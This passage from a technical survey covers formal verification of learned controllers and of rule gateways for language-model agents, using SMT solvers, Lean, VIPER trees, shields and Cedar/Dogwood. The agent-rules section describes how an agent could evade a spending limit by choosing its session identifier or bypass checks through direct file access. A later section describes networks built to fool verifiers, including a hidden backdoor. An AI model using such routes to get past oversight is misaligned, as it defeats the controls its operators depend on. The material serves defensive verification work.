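A single function can also prove that the loop reaches a goal and stays safe on the way. For the two-neuron loop, let V = x. Runs start with V at 1.9 or below, and the unsafe states have V above 3. While V is between 0.1 and 1.9, it falls by at least 0.05 each step. The state therefore never rises above 1.9 and reaches 0.1 or below within 36 steps.

This V also keeps the query in linear arithmetic, as does a certificate that is itself a ReLU network if the plant is linear. The query for a ReLU certificate needs one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, for V(x) and V(x'). In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), Udayan Mandal, Guy Amir and colleagues used Marabou to check a spacecraft controller trained by reinforcement learning.

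With random disturbances, the guarantee becomes a probability. In the version that Kong and colleagues use, V is never negative, starts at 1 or below, is at least β in the unsafe set, and falls on average until the state reaches the goal. The loop then reaches the goal before any unsafe state with a probability of at least 1 − 1/β, which is 99 percent for β = 100. The reason is roughly that a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and tends to fall can reach 100 in at most one run out of a hundred.

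### Language models as proposers

A certificate can be a formula instead of a network. In BarrierBench, a set of 100 safety problems that Ali Taheri and colleagues presented in 2025, a language model proposes such formulas as barrier certificates and receives the solver's counterexamples as feedback. Z3 and Yices check the formulas after Taylor polynomials replace any sines and cosines, which changes the plant. For example, the first two terms for sin x are x − x³/6, which gives −0.10 at x = 2.5, where the sine is 0.60. A proof about the polynomial applies to the original plant only if the inequality also allows for this error.

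LLM2Cert, the October 2026 system of Cao and colleagues, keeps the original equations and adds the proof assistant Lean. The team also built a new benchmark from 233 published problems, including all of BarrierBench. They removed duplicates, close variants and problems that were easier than they looked, which left 80 systems. Only 32 of the BarrierBench problems remained. In 54 of those removed, the control input cancelled the nonlinear terms or the extra state variables added nothing of substance. The team then added 11 harder versions of published problems and 14 new systems with five to ten state variables. Of the resulting 105 systems, 54 concern safety, 26 stability, 12 regions of attraction and 13 sets that the loop cannot leave.

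For each system, a language model proposes a certificate and, if the plant has control inputs, a policy. The program tests the proposal on a few thousand sampled states and returns any violation to the model. A proposal that passes becomes a list of proof obligations, one for each condition the certificate must meet. In the cosine example there were four: the actions stay within their limits, B ≥ 0 on the starting states, B < 0 on the unsafe states, and B rises on the boundary. A router sends each obligation either to the SMT solvers, with a limit of 30 seconds, or directly to Lean. If the solvers return delta-sat or run out of time, the obligation also goes to Lean. For each obligation sent to Lean, the model has up to 15 minutes to write a proof and repair it using Lean's error messages, and it may never weaken the statement it has to prove. The model has at most five proposals and 40 minutes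 per system.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 systems, in an average of about eight minutes each. The table compares this result with those of restricted versions. The version without feedback could use both SMT and Lean, but its result includes only systems verified on the first attempt.

| Version | Published systems (80) | Harder versions (11) | New systems (14) | Total (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
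| Full | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |
| No feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| SMT only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |

The 81 successes include eight of the ten problems that BarrierBench had listed as unsolved. In six of the 24 failures, the program had no readable proposal before the deadline, and most of the rest ended when a Lean proof ran out of time, so those systems may still have certificates.

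### What SMT could settle alone

To compare the solvers directly with Lean, Cao and colleagues gave each method the same obligations from the 81 successful certificates, with up to 15 minutes for each one. The times are averages over the systems that each method verified.

| Method | Polynomial systems (41) | Average time | Other systems (40) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT only | 41 | 1.7 seconds | 18 | 8.3 seconds |
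| Lean only | 30 | 512 seconds | 34 | 638 seconds |
| Router with both | 41 | 2.5 seconds | 40 | 239 seconds |

The 41 polynomial systems were in the sample because SMT had settled every obligation for them in the full run without Lean, so its perfect score on them is weak evidence of its ability. SMT's speed advantage over Lean is real, and so is its weakness on the other systems, which contain functions such as sine or the exponential. Raising the time limit from 30 to 900 seconds per obligation increased the number of certificates SMT verified only from 58 to 59.

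Most of the obligations that the SMT solvers left unsettled involve the plant's motion. When the solvers ran first, they settled all 151 obligations about the value at the fixed point, the sign of V and whether one set contains another, as well as all nine about limits on the actions. Of the 26 they left for Lean, 20 required a function to decrease along the motion or a set to contain the state after one step. Three more required V to grow without bound in every direction, a condition that global stability proofs need but LLM2Cert does not encode for SMT.

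Cao and colleagues ran five older tools on the 51 systems that at least one of them could handle. Under their own rules, which may include a hole around the target or a numerical tolerance, the tools verified 19 systems. Only 11 of those certificates passed when the conditions were exact. The other eight are not necessarily wrong. The solver returned delta-sat for four, and four from a method based on numerical optimisation failed a stricter recheck. Fossil 2.0 verified eight of 49 systems under its own rules, and five of those certificates passed under the exact conditions. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 but missed two that an older tool had solved. LLM2Cert's developers chose the benchmark and the 40-minute limit, so the comparison may favour their system, but the drop from 19 to 11 does not depend on which tool is best.

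### Formulas and networks

LLM2Cert's policies are not much like neural controllers. Many of the 105 plants have no control input, so they have no policy to verify. For plants with a control input, LLM2Cert prompts the language model to prefer a constant or linear formula and to use exact fractions. The two actions in the cosine example, each a quotient of two polynomials, are among the more elaborate. The closest to a neural network is the one-neuron pendulum controller of Zhou and colleagues, which the benchmark supplies ready-made.

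LLM2Cert is good evidence about nonlinear plants with simple policies, but weak evidence about policies with thousands of trained weights. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, gave dReal a Lorenz query with 80 tanh neurons in the controller and another 80 in the certificate. The success on polynomial systems also does not transfer to ReLU networks, even when the plant is polynomial, because the solver may have to repeat the polynomial reasoning for many activation patterns.

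## Policies written as trees, programs or rules

LLM2Cert avoids neural controllers by having a language model write the policy as a short formula. An engineer who has already trained a network can instead copy its behaviour into a simpler form and deploy the copy. A common choice is a decision tree, in which each test compares one state variable with a fixed number and the results lead to a leaf that holds the action.

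For the plant x' = 1.5x + u, a very small tree is

if x ≤ 0.7, then u = 0; otherwise u = −1.

A solver needs to check only two cases to prove that a state x between 0 and 2 stays in that range. If x ≤ 0.7, the next state is 1.5x, which is at most 1.05. If x is larger, the next state is 1.5x − 1, which lies between 0.05 and 2. Each further test adds one leaf to a tree, whereas each further ReLU in a neural network can double the number of activation patterns.

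### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, presented VIPER, an algorithm that trains a tree to imitate a network. The network's own runs are not enough as training data, because the tree will make small mistakes and reach states that the network never visited. An older method, DAGGER, therefore lets the copy act and records what the expert would have done in each state. VIPER builds on it:

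1. Run the network several times and record the states along the way. From the second round on, run the latest tree instead.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a sample from the data in which states where a mistake is costly appear more often.
4. Train a new tree on this sample with CART, a standard algorithm for decision trees.
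5. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

The weight of a state s in step 3 is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after action a, V(s) is the total if the network acts as usual, and the minimum is over all actions. For example, when a pole is about to fall, the right push might lead to a total of 200 and the wrong one to 20, which gives a weight of 180. When the pole is upright, the totals might be 200 and 199. VIPER then draws the first state 180 times as often as the second.

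Bastani and colleagues prove that this weighting helps learners with a convex training loss. The reward lost through imitation then grows in proportion to the length of a run, rather than its square, as long as the copy is accurate in the critical states. The theorem does not cover decision trees, so the evidence for VIPER comes from experiments. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, and DAGGER needed 7,967.

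| Task | Nodes | Reward, tree | Reward, network | Property checked | Method and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | the action stays the same for small changes to a state | linear programming, under 3 seconds per state |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | the paddle never misses the ball | Z3, under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | the pole stays up for ten steps | Z3, 1.5 seconds |
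| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 | 200 | – | the state converges to the target | sum-of-squares optimisation, 3.9 seconds |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | none | – |

The robustness check for Atari Pong is easy because the states that lead to any one leaf of the tree form a box, so the check only has to measure the distance from the given state to the nearest box with a different action. Bastani and colleagues also ran Reluplex on a network with the same inputs. Of the five states they tested, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four and more than an hour on the fifth. Network verifiers have become much faster since, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

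### A fault in a perfect player

One of these tasks is a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high and a paddle has to stop it at the bottom. The ball starts in the upper half and moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so unless the paddle misses, it returns to the upper half within 40 steps. Z3 searches for a starting state from which it fails to return. If there is none, the paddle never misses, because each return is itself an allowed starting state. A policy tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, which allows about 10⁴⁸ sequences of leaves over 40 steps, but Z3 solved the query in under five seconds.

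Z3 returned sat, meaning it had found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The same tree had averaged the maximum reward over 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues studied the counterexample and found two repairs, which were to add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the faulty region, or to lengthen the paddle from 8 to 9 units. Z3 then proved that each repaired version never loses.

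The cart-pole safety proof is much weaker. It covers ten steps from starting states where every variable is within 0.05 of zero, and it replaces the plant's equations with a linear approximation.

For the balancing task, neither the network nor the first tree was stable, because the reward only required that the pole not fall. The small tree at the start of this section is also safe but never settles at 0. From 0.1 the state goes through 0.15, 0.23, 0.34, 0.51 and 0.76, drops to 0.14, and starts to climb again. To get a stable policy for the balancing task, Bastani and colleagues trained another tree, with a linear formula at each leaf, to imitate a conventional controller known to be stable near the target. Their proof for this tree covers states within 0.03 of the target in every variable, and again uses an approximate model of the plant.

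### Is a proof about the tree enough?

VIPER's proof covers the tree but not the network, which is an obvious objection to the method. In simplified Pong, for example, the tree had a fault that the original network did not. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether the network has other faults.

Engineers deploy the tree and use the network only as a teacher, so the network's faults matter only if the tree has copied them, in which case the solver can find them in the tree. This removes the need to verify the network for tasks where a tree performs as well, but it does not help where engineers would have to give up too much performance. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree lost about 4 percent of the reward despite having almost 10,000 nodes, and they report no proof about it.

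A tree also needs meaningful inputs. The Atari tree was trained to imitate a network that works on images, but the tree itself takes quantities such as the ball's position and speed, which other software has to extract from the image. The proof does not cover that software. Bastani and colleagues consider this acceptable because a model of the plant needs such quantities anyway.

Trees that a solver can handle are not necessarily easy for people to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees are not interpretable, since a person cannot carry out the computation that explains an action. Smaller trees may be possible, because VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER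 to several agents in the same environment.

### Programs as policies

A programmatic policy is a short program in a restricted language. It can combine tests with arithmetic, and sometimes with loops. For states of 0 or more, the two-neuron controller is equivalent to the program

if x ≤ 1, then u = −x; otherwise u = −1.

A solver treats each path through a loop-free program as one case, like a leaf of a tree. If how many times a loop runs depends on the state, the engineer has to bound that number or find an invariant, as with a control loop.

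Finding a good program is harder than checking it. A 2018 method by Abhinav Verma and others produces programs by imitating a network, but Bastani and colleagues say that networks outperformed these programs even on cart-pole. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) uses reinforcement learning to help find programs for simulated tasks such as cleaning a house, and compares them with VIPER trees. Language models have since made it possible to produce programs without a trained teacher to imitate, as in LLM2Cert.

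### Shields

If the network is the only controller that performs well enough, engineers can keep it and verify a filter around it, called a shield in reinforcement learning. The shield replaces unsafe actions while the system runs. Software can use VerSAILLE's control envelopes to do the same.

Suppose that states above 3 are unsafe for the plant x' = 1.5x + u, and that u must lie between −1 and 0. It is not enough to block actions that lead directly to an unsafe state. At x = 2.5 such a shield would permit u = −1, which leads to 2.75, and from there even the strongest push leads to 3.125. The shield has to keep the state in a range where a safe action always remains available, such as 0 to 2:

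if 0 ≤ 1.5x + u ≤ 2, apply the proposed u; otherwise apply the action of the two-neuron controller.

A proposed action passes this test only if it keeps the state between 0 and 2. The replacement action also keeps the state in this range, as an earlier query proved for the two-neuron controller. The loop is therefore safe for all time from any start in the range, whatever the network proposes. The network can be any size because it does not appear in the query.

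If the network always proposes u = 0, the shield keeps the state below 2, but the state never settles at 0. The proof depends on the model of the plant. If the state actually grows by 60 percent per step instead of the modeled 50, even the replacement action moves it from 2 to 2.2.

A shield can also operate during training, so that the learner explores without entering unsafe states. The network may then learn to rely on the shield, and if engineers later remove it, they lose the safety guarantee.

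### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to issue a refund or run a command. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, name customer service as one area where such agents do not reliably follow business rules. The language model is far too large for the methods of the previous sections, but each tool call is a short structured message, and an SMT solver can analyse rules about such messages. Theories of strings are useful because many rules compare names or file types.

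Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses such rules in its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as untrusted, because it can make mistakes and outsiders can manipulate it through the text it reads. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call that no rule permits. Engineers write the rules in Cedar, a small language without loops. One example rule permits refunds below $500, and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order.

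The guarantee combines two checks. Let R(c) mean that the rules permit the call c, and let P(c) be a property the company wants, such as "no refund is $1,000 or more". Before deployment, a solver looks for a call with

R(c) and not P(c).

If the query is unsat, every call that R permits satisfies P. At runtime, the gateway evaluates R for each call, which takes a simple calculation and no solver. Together, the two checks establish that every call that passes the gateway satisfies P.

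Neither check involves the language model, so the result holds for any model. It does not establish which calls a model will attempt or whether they serve the task. It also does not show that P is the right property. For example, an agent could issue ten refunds of $499 to the same customer and satisfy P with every call.

### Google's verifier and Cedar Analysis

Google released a verifier in August 2026 for the Common Expression Language (CEL), which is used to write short conditions, such as which software a computing cluster may run. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) confirms that the verifier uses Z3. Google built it mainly because AI agents, which can be subject to such rules, now also write and revise them.

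In one of Google's examples, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production only. An agent rewrites it as

(production and port = 80) or port = 443.

The verifier looks for an input on which the old and new versions differ, and finds port 443 outside production. In another example, which concerns software with special privileges, the engineer states that an unapproved request from a non-administrator must never succeed. The verifier finds one that succeeds, because an earlier condition admits all privileged software to production without checking for approval.

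The verifier returns "Inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a custom function that it cannot translate. According to Google, every violation it reports is therefore real. It searches nested data, such as lists within lists, only to an adjustable depth, so a proof does not rule out a difference below that depth.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a similar tool for Cedar that translates rules into SMT formulas and passes them to solvers such as cvc5. The tool can compare two versions of a rule set and report whether the new one permits more. In an AWS example, the old version gives a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. The new version narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. It therefore permits a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old version refused, although the added condition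 makes the rule look stricter.

Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that subtle mistakes in the translation into SMT can silently invalidate an analysis and are hard to find by testing. AWS therefore wrote the translator in Lean and proved it correct. NVIDIA is working on related methods for its OpenShell project, and Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces Z3 as a way to reason about changes to an agent's permissions.

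### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026 AWS announced Greenlight, a service that also helps companies write the rules. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts the rules from business documents, procedures and records of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to find conflicting rules and unintended routes to resources. After a team approves the rules, the gateway or a sandbox called Strands Box blocks calls that violate them. Cedar Analysis uses cvc5, but the article does not name a solver for Greenlight.

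ITWeb quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, arguing for the service on the grounds that an error rate of 0.1 percent, repeated over 1,000 loops, leaves only about a 35 percent chance of success, and that mathematical proof makes it impossible for an agent to break a specified rule. His calculation is roughly right (the figure is closer to 37 percent), but proving that an agent cannot break a rule does not show that it will complete its task. If the agent attempts a forbidden refund, the gateway blocks it, but the customer's problem remains unsolved.

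Shawn Bice, also of AWS, was more careful in an interview with the Czech magazine Computertrends, *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. He said that a proof applies only to the rules and system the customer has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several. Greenlight can show that the legal and finance departments have given an agent contradictory rules, but people have to decide which rule to change.

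### Rules about sequences of calls

Preventing the ten refunds of $499 requires a rule about the agent's earlier calls. Cedar cannot express such a rule because it evaluates each request separately. In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can. A Dogwood rule can, for example, permit a sale of shares only if someone approved it within the past hour.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reported in August that Cedar's analysis tools do not support rules with these more expressive conditions. The gateway can still enforce them, but the solver cannot check in advance that they have the intended effect. Computertrends describes Greenlight as examining combinations of tool calls, so AWS may since have found a way to analyse some of these rules.

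Rules that depend on an agent's history are easy to get wrong. InfoQ gives the example of a $5,000 limit on an agent's transfers. If the rule adds up completed transfers, an agent can request three transfers of $2,000 at once, and all three pass because none has been completed yet. If the rule adds up requests, it stops the third. AWS's *Temporal policies* also warns that a new session starts a new count, and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. An agent program that can choose this identifier could evade the limit without violating the rule in any session.

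Enforcement also depends on ordinary software. Strands Box sends an agent's commands, code, tool calls and network traffic through checkpoints that consult a Dogwood engine. But according to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), if a developer gives the agent direct access to a file, the operating system handles reads and writes to it, and the engine neither checks nor records them. A rule that blocks network requests after the agent has read customer data would not take effect if the data were in such a file. Marc Brooker of AWS also acknowledges that the checkpoints contain complex code and that a bug there could let an agent bypass the rules.

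## What an "unsat" answer guarantees

An unsat answer proves that a formula has no solution. To conclude that a controller on a real machine is safe, an engineer has to add five premises:

1. The solver made no mistake, so the formula really has no solution.
2. The network on the hardware computes the same actions as the network in the formula, where the arithmetic is usually exact.
3. The physical system moves as the plant's equations predict.
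4. The sensors deliver the inputs that the formula assumes.
5. The property in the formula is the one the engineer meant.

If one of them is false, the proof still holds for the model, but the real controller may fail. All five have turned out to be false in practice, though not always with a learned controller.

### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers themselves have bugs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, mention that Reluplex and MIPVerify, a verifier based on integer programming, had occasionally returned wrong results on large benchmarks. The yearly verification competition now counts such errors and deducts 150 points for each, while a correct answer earns 10. The table combines the main-track figures that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP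 2025)* with those of Ladner and colleagues for 2026. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
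| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

For comparison, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 queries correctly in 2026 and NeuralSAT answered 2,637. Agate's developer describes the tool as an early version. The counts also include sat answers without a valid counterexample, which are less dangerous than false unsat answers. The reports do not separate the two.

The two columns for 2025 differ because of rounding. The organisers found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so they also scored the tools with a small tolerance. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, and each could turn another tool's unsat answer into an error. SobolBox's accepted unsat answers fell from 1,122 to 740. Some of the rejected answers may have been right, since loosening an unsatisfiable query can give it a solution, as with dReal's delta-sat. In 2026, a counterexample therefore had to satisfy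 the original constraints exactly to refute an unsat answer.

Other errors probably remain uncounted, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance and a false unsat goes unnoticed unless some tool finds a counterexample. Two sets of test problems address this. SoundnessBench contains only queries with solutions, some of them deliberately hard to find, so any unsat answer points to a bug. SAT ReLU consists of networks built from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable propositional formulas.

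### Proofs that a small program can check

Anyone can check a sat answer by running the network on the counterexample. An unsat answer needs a proof, and for linear constraints a short list of numbers is enough. Take the contradiction from the query traced earlier, with the strict inequality relaxed:

x ≤ 2.5, u = −1 and 1.5x + u ≥ 3.

Move everything to one side, so that the constraints become 2.5 − x ≥ 0, −1 − u = 0 and 1.5x + u − 3 ≥ 0. Then multiply the first by 1.5 and add all three:

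1.5(2.5 − x) + (−1 − u) + (1.5x + u − 3) = −0.25.

Any solution would make the left side zero or more, but x and u cancel and leave −0.25, so there is no solution. The multipliers 1.5, 1 and 1 are enough to prove this. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear equations and inequalities of this form has no solution. The multipliers must be nonnegative for inequalities but can have either sign for equations. The simplex algorithm can produce these multipliers as it runs.

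ReLUs require case splits, so Marabou records a proof tree. Each branching point is a split, and each end point, or leaf, holds the multipliers for one contradiction. The absolute-value network from the section on Reluplex, with x between −1 and 1, gives a small example. To prove that its output y = h₁ + h₂ cannot reach 1.5, three leaves are enough:

| Leaf | Constraints there | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
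| First neuron inactive | h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 1 |
| First active, second inactive | h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ = 0 | y ≤ 1 |
| Both active | h₁ = x and h₂ = −x | y = 0 |

A checker confirms that each split covers both cases of a ReLU in the query, then checks each leaf by multiplying and adding. It needs no simplex procedure and no rules for choosing splits, so it can be far smaller than the solver.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues proved their checker correct in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. An earlier checker for Marabou, written in C++, had no such proof and used floating-point numbers, whereas theirs uses exact arithmetic. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the program they verified is the one they run. Their theorem states that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query has no solution. The proof uses only the easy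 half of Farkas' lemma, that suitable multipliers rule out a solution. If Marabou fails to find multipliers, the checker rejects the tree, which may leave a correct "unsat" answer unconfirmed but cannot cause a wrong one to be accepted.

In tests, the checker accepted all 456 proofs for queries about a vehicle-collision predictor with 137 ReLUs and robot-navigation policies with 32. Each proof was smaller than 5 megabytes.

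| Average time per query (seconds) | Collision predictor | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the answer | 5.40 | 5.62 |
| C++ checker | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Verified checker | 24.64 | 26.72 |

The verified check took more than four times as long as finding the answer. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this to exact arithmetic and to simple data structures that are easy to reason about, so more efficient structures might shorten the check.

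A more serious limitation is that some of Marabou's shortcuts had to be turned off because nobody had yet proved that the Imandra code for checking them was correct. One was the bound deduction that made a second split unnecessary when Reluplex solved the absolute-value example. Marabou relies on such deductions for larger networks. It also does not produce proofs for its approximations of smooth activations such as tanh.

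The theorem takes Marabou's internal query as given, so it does not cover the translation of the network file and property into that query. Even so, a small verified program is much easier to trust than the whole solver, and LLM2Cert uses Lean proofs for the same reason. The competition's organisers want to require proofs for unsat answers eventually.

### Exact networks and rounded ones

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex's double-precision arithmetic does not guarantee soundness. An exact solver would remove this problem, but it would still verify the network as computed in exact arithmetic, whereas the network running on hardware rounds after nearly every operation.

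Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows if it is computed exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows that it can decrease in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

Jia and Rinard used such errors to make image classifiers fail where MIPVerify had declared them robust:

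1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just accepts the network as robust around it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted variation of this image that comes closest to changing the classification.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding errors change it.

Tests on 32 handwritten digits and 32 small photographs, with five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers, found failures in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast method called Winograd convolution, which has larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of 64 cases, and the other four methods together failed in 50 of 256. The correctness of a verdict can therefore depend on which software library runs the network.

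These images were deliberately borderline. CROWN, an incomplete verifier with somewhat loose bounds, verified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, so the attack failed against it. Jia and Rinard had to construct a special network for an attack on CROWN to succeed.

A malicious supplier could build a network that exploits rounding to fool a verifier. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built one whose answer depends on the order of an addition. In 64-bit arithmetic, (2⁵⁴ − 2⁵⁴) + 1 is 1, but (2⁵⁴ + 1) − 2⁵⁴ is 0. The deployed network adds in the first order and sometimes changes its answer, while the verifier loses the 1 and reports that the answer never changes. The verifier they tested, MIPVerify, was wrong on all 8,500 versions of the network with each of three optimisation programs.

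Weights of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues spread the factor over 50 layers, with an average weight of about 2.1. MIPVerify still gave wrong answers for at least 95 percent of these networks with all three programs. They also hid a backdoor in a digit classifier the same way. A single bright pixel in the corner of the image activates the backdoor. Changing the weights very slightly defeats this attack, but they expect that others are possible.

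Ordinary networks appear to be much less vulnerable. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has a formal correctness proof. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the gap between two class scores can change with the input. If the top score leads every other by more than Lε, every input within distance ε gets the same classification, at least in exact arithmetic.

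Murray found false certificates for all three 32-bit image classifiers tested, but only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found none. With 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared for distances of up to about 0.009, so the 32-bit result does not carry over to hardware that uses shorter formats.

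Murray then sabotaged a digit classifier by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but the huge intermediate values leave large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, yet 24 of the 9,549 certified images had false certificates. For a similarly altered photograph classifier, 370 of the certified images, or 7.9 percent, had false certificates. The certifier could not detect the difference because it does not check rounding errors.

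For a team that trains its own controller, the more likely danger is a property that holds without any margin. The range from 0 to 2 in the two-neuron loop is an example. If rounding makes the controller push with −0.9999999 instead of −1 at x = 2, the next state is 2.0000001, and about 40 steps later the state is above 3. The range from 0 to 1.9 is safer because the next state is at most 1.85, so only an error above 0.05 could push it past 1.9.

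Small errors can also accumulate without an unstable loop. In 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers. The battery's clock counted tenths of a second, and its software used a slightly rounded value of 0.1 to convert them to seconds. After about 100 hours, the calculated time was wrong by a third of a second.

### Remedies for rounding

Engineers could add a safety margin by verifying a slightly stronger property than they need, but Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary margin gives no guarantee. The margin must come from a proven bound on the rounding error. Murray computes such a bound for every input within distance ε, and requires the top score's lead to exceed this error as well as Lε. The method takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It loses few certificates except on the photograph classifier,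 where measurements before deployment recover most of the loss.

Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is separate and unverified. The method also excludes tanh and sigmoid, whose implementations round, so it would not cover the tanh controllers of the racing drone. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers also account for floating-point rounding. Bounds that account for rounding depend on the order in which the software performs its operations, so Jia and Rinard ask developers to state which implementations their results cover.

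Another approach is to remove the ambiguity from the network. If all activations are multiples of 0.25 and all weights are multiples of 0.5, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 0.125. As long as the hardware's error stays below 0.0625, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.125 recovers the exact sum. Quantized networks that use only integers avoid floating point. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, encode such networks bit by bit as integer programs, an alternative to the bit-vector queries described earlier.

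The most direct remedy would be to verify the program that runs, including its mathematical library. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight program verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C. On average, they returned a correct verdict in 11 percent of cases and a wrong one in 3 percent, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. Replacing the library's functions with explicit code made little difference. For now, a proof about the exact network combined with a bound on rounding error is more trustworthy.

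### The plant

Errors in the plant model can be far larger than rounding errors. The first Ariane 5 rocket, worth about 370 million dollars, broke up in 1996 after a velocity-related number in its guidance software overflowed a 16-bit integer. The software came from Ariane 4, whose engineers had concluded that the number would always fit. That was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster.

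Proofs about learned controllers depend on similar assumptions, such as the level-flying intruder in Teuber and colleagues' collision-avoidance proof. An engineer can relax some of them by putting a range of plants into the query. Suppose the state of the two-neuron loop grows by anything from 40 to 60 percent per step before the controller acts. A product of two variables would take the query out of linear arithmetic, but a new variable g avoids this:

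1.4x ≤ g ≤ 1.6x and x' = g + u.

The range from 0 to 2 now fails, as the shield example in the previous section showed. The range from 0 to 1.66 passes, since the next state is at most 1.656. This proof covers every growth rate in the interval, even one that changes from step to step, but the set of safe starting states is smaller.

The solver cannot establish that the interval contains the true growth rate. That takes measurements, and a worn motor or a heavier load can later move the rate outside the interval. Monitoring software can compare each new state with the model's prediction and switch to a backup controller if they don't match. It detects a change only after it happens, so the safe range must include enough margin for the backup controller to act.

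### The sensors

Most of the queries in the earlier sections assume that the controller receives the true state, so an "unsat" answer to them does not cover sensor errors. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor overstated the plane's angle to the airflow. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing's revised version compares the readings of two sensors and does not act if they disagree.

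To include sensor error in a query, the engineer distinguishes the state x from the reading m. For an error of up to 0.1, the controller receives m instead of x, where

x − 0.1 ≤ m ≤ x + 0.1.

This exposes a new weakness in the two-neuron loop. If x = 0 and m = 0.1, the controller pushes with −0.1 and the state becomes −0.1. The controller cannot push upwards, so the state moves further below zero at every step, even if all later readings are correct. Adding a third neuron, ReLU(−m), to the action fixes this, and a solver can then prove that the state always stays in the range from −0.2 to 2.

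Cameras are much harder, because no simple formula describes which images a given state can produce. Ladner and colleagues describe a test problem in which an indoor robot recognises objects. It covers camera movements of, for example, 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than a working robot's. Another problem puts a second network in front of the classifier to generate distorted images. Verification then covers every image this network can generate within the chosen limits, but somebody still has to show that these images include real distortions.

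### The property

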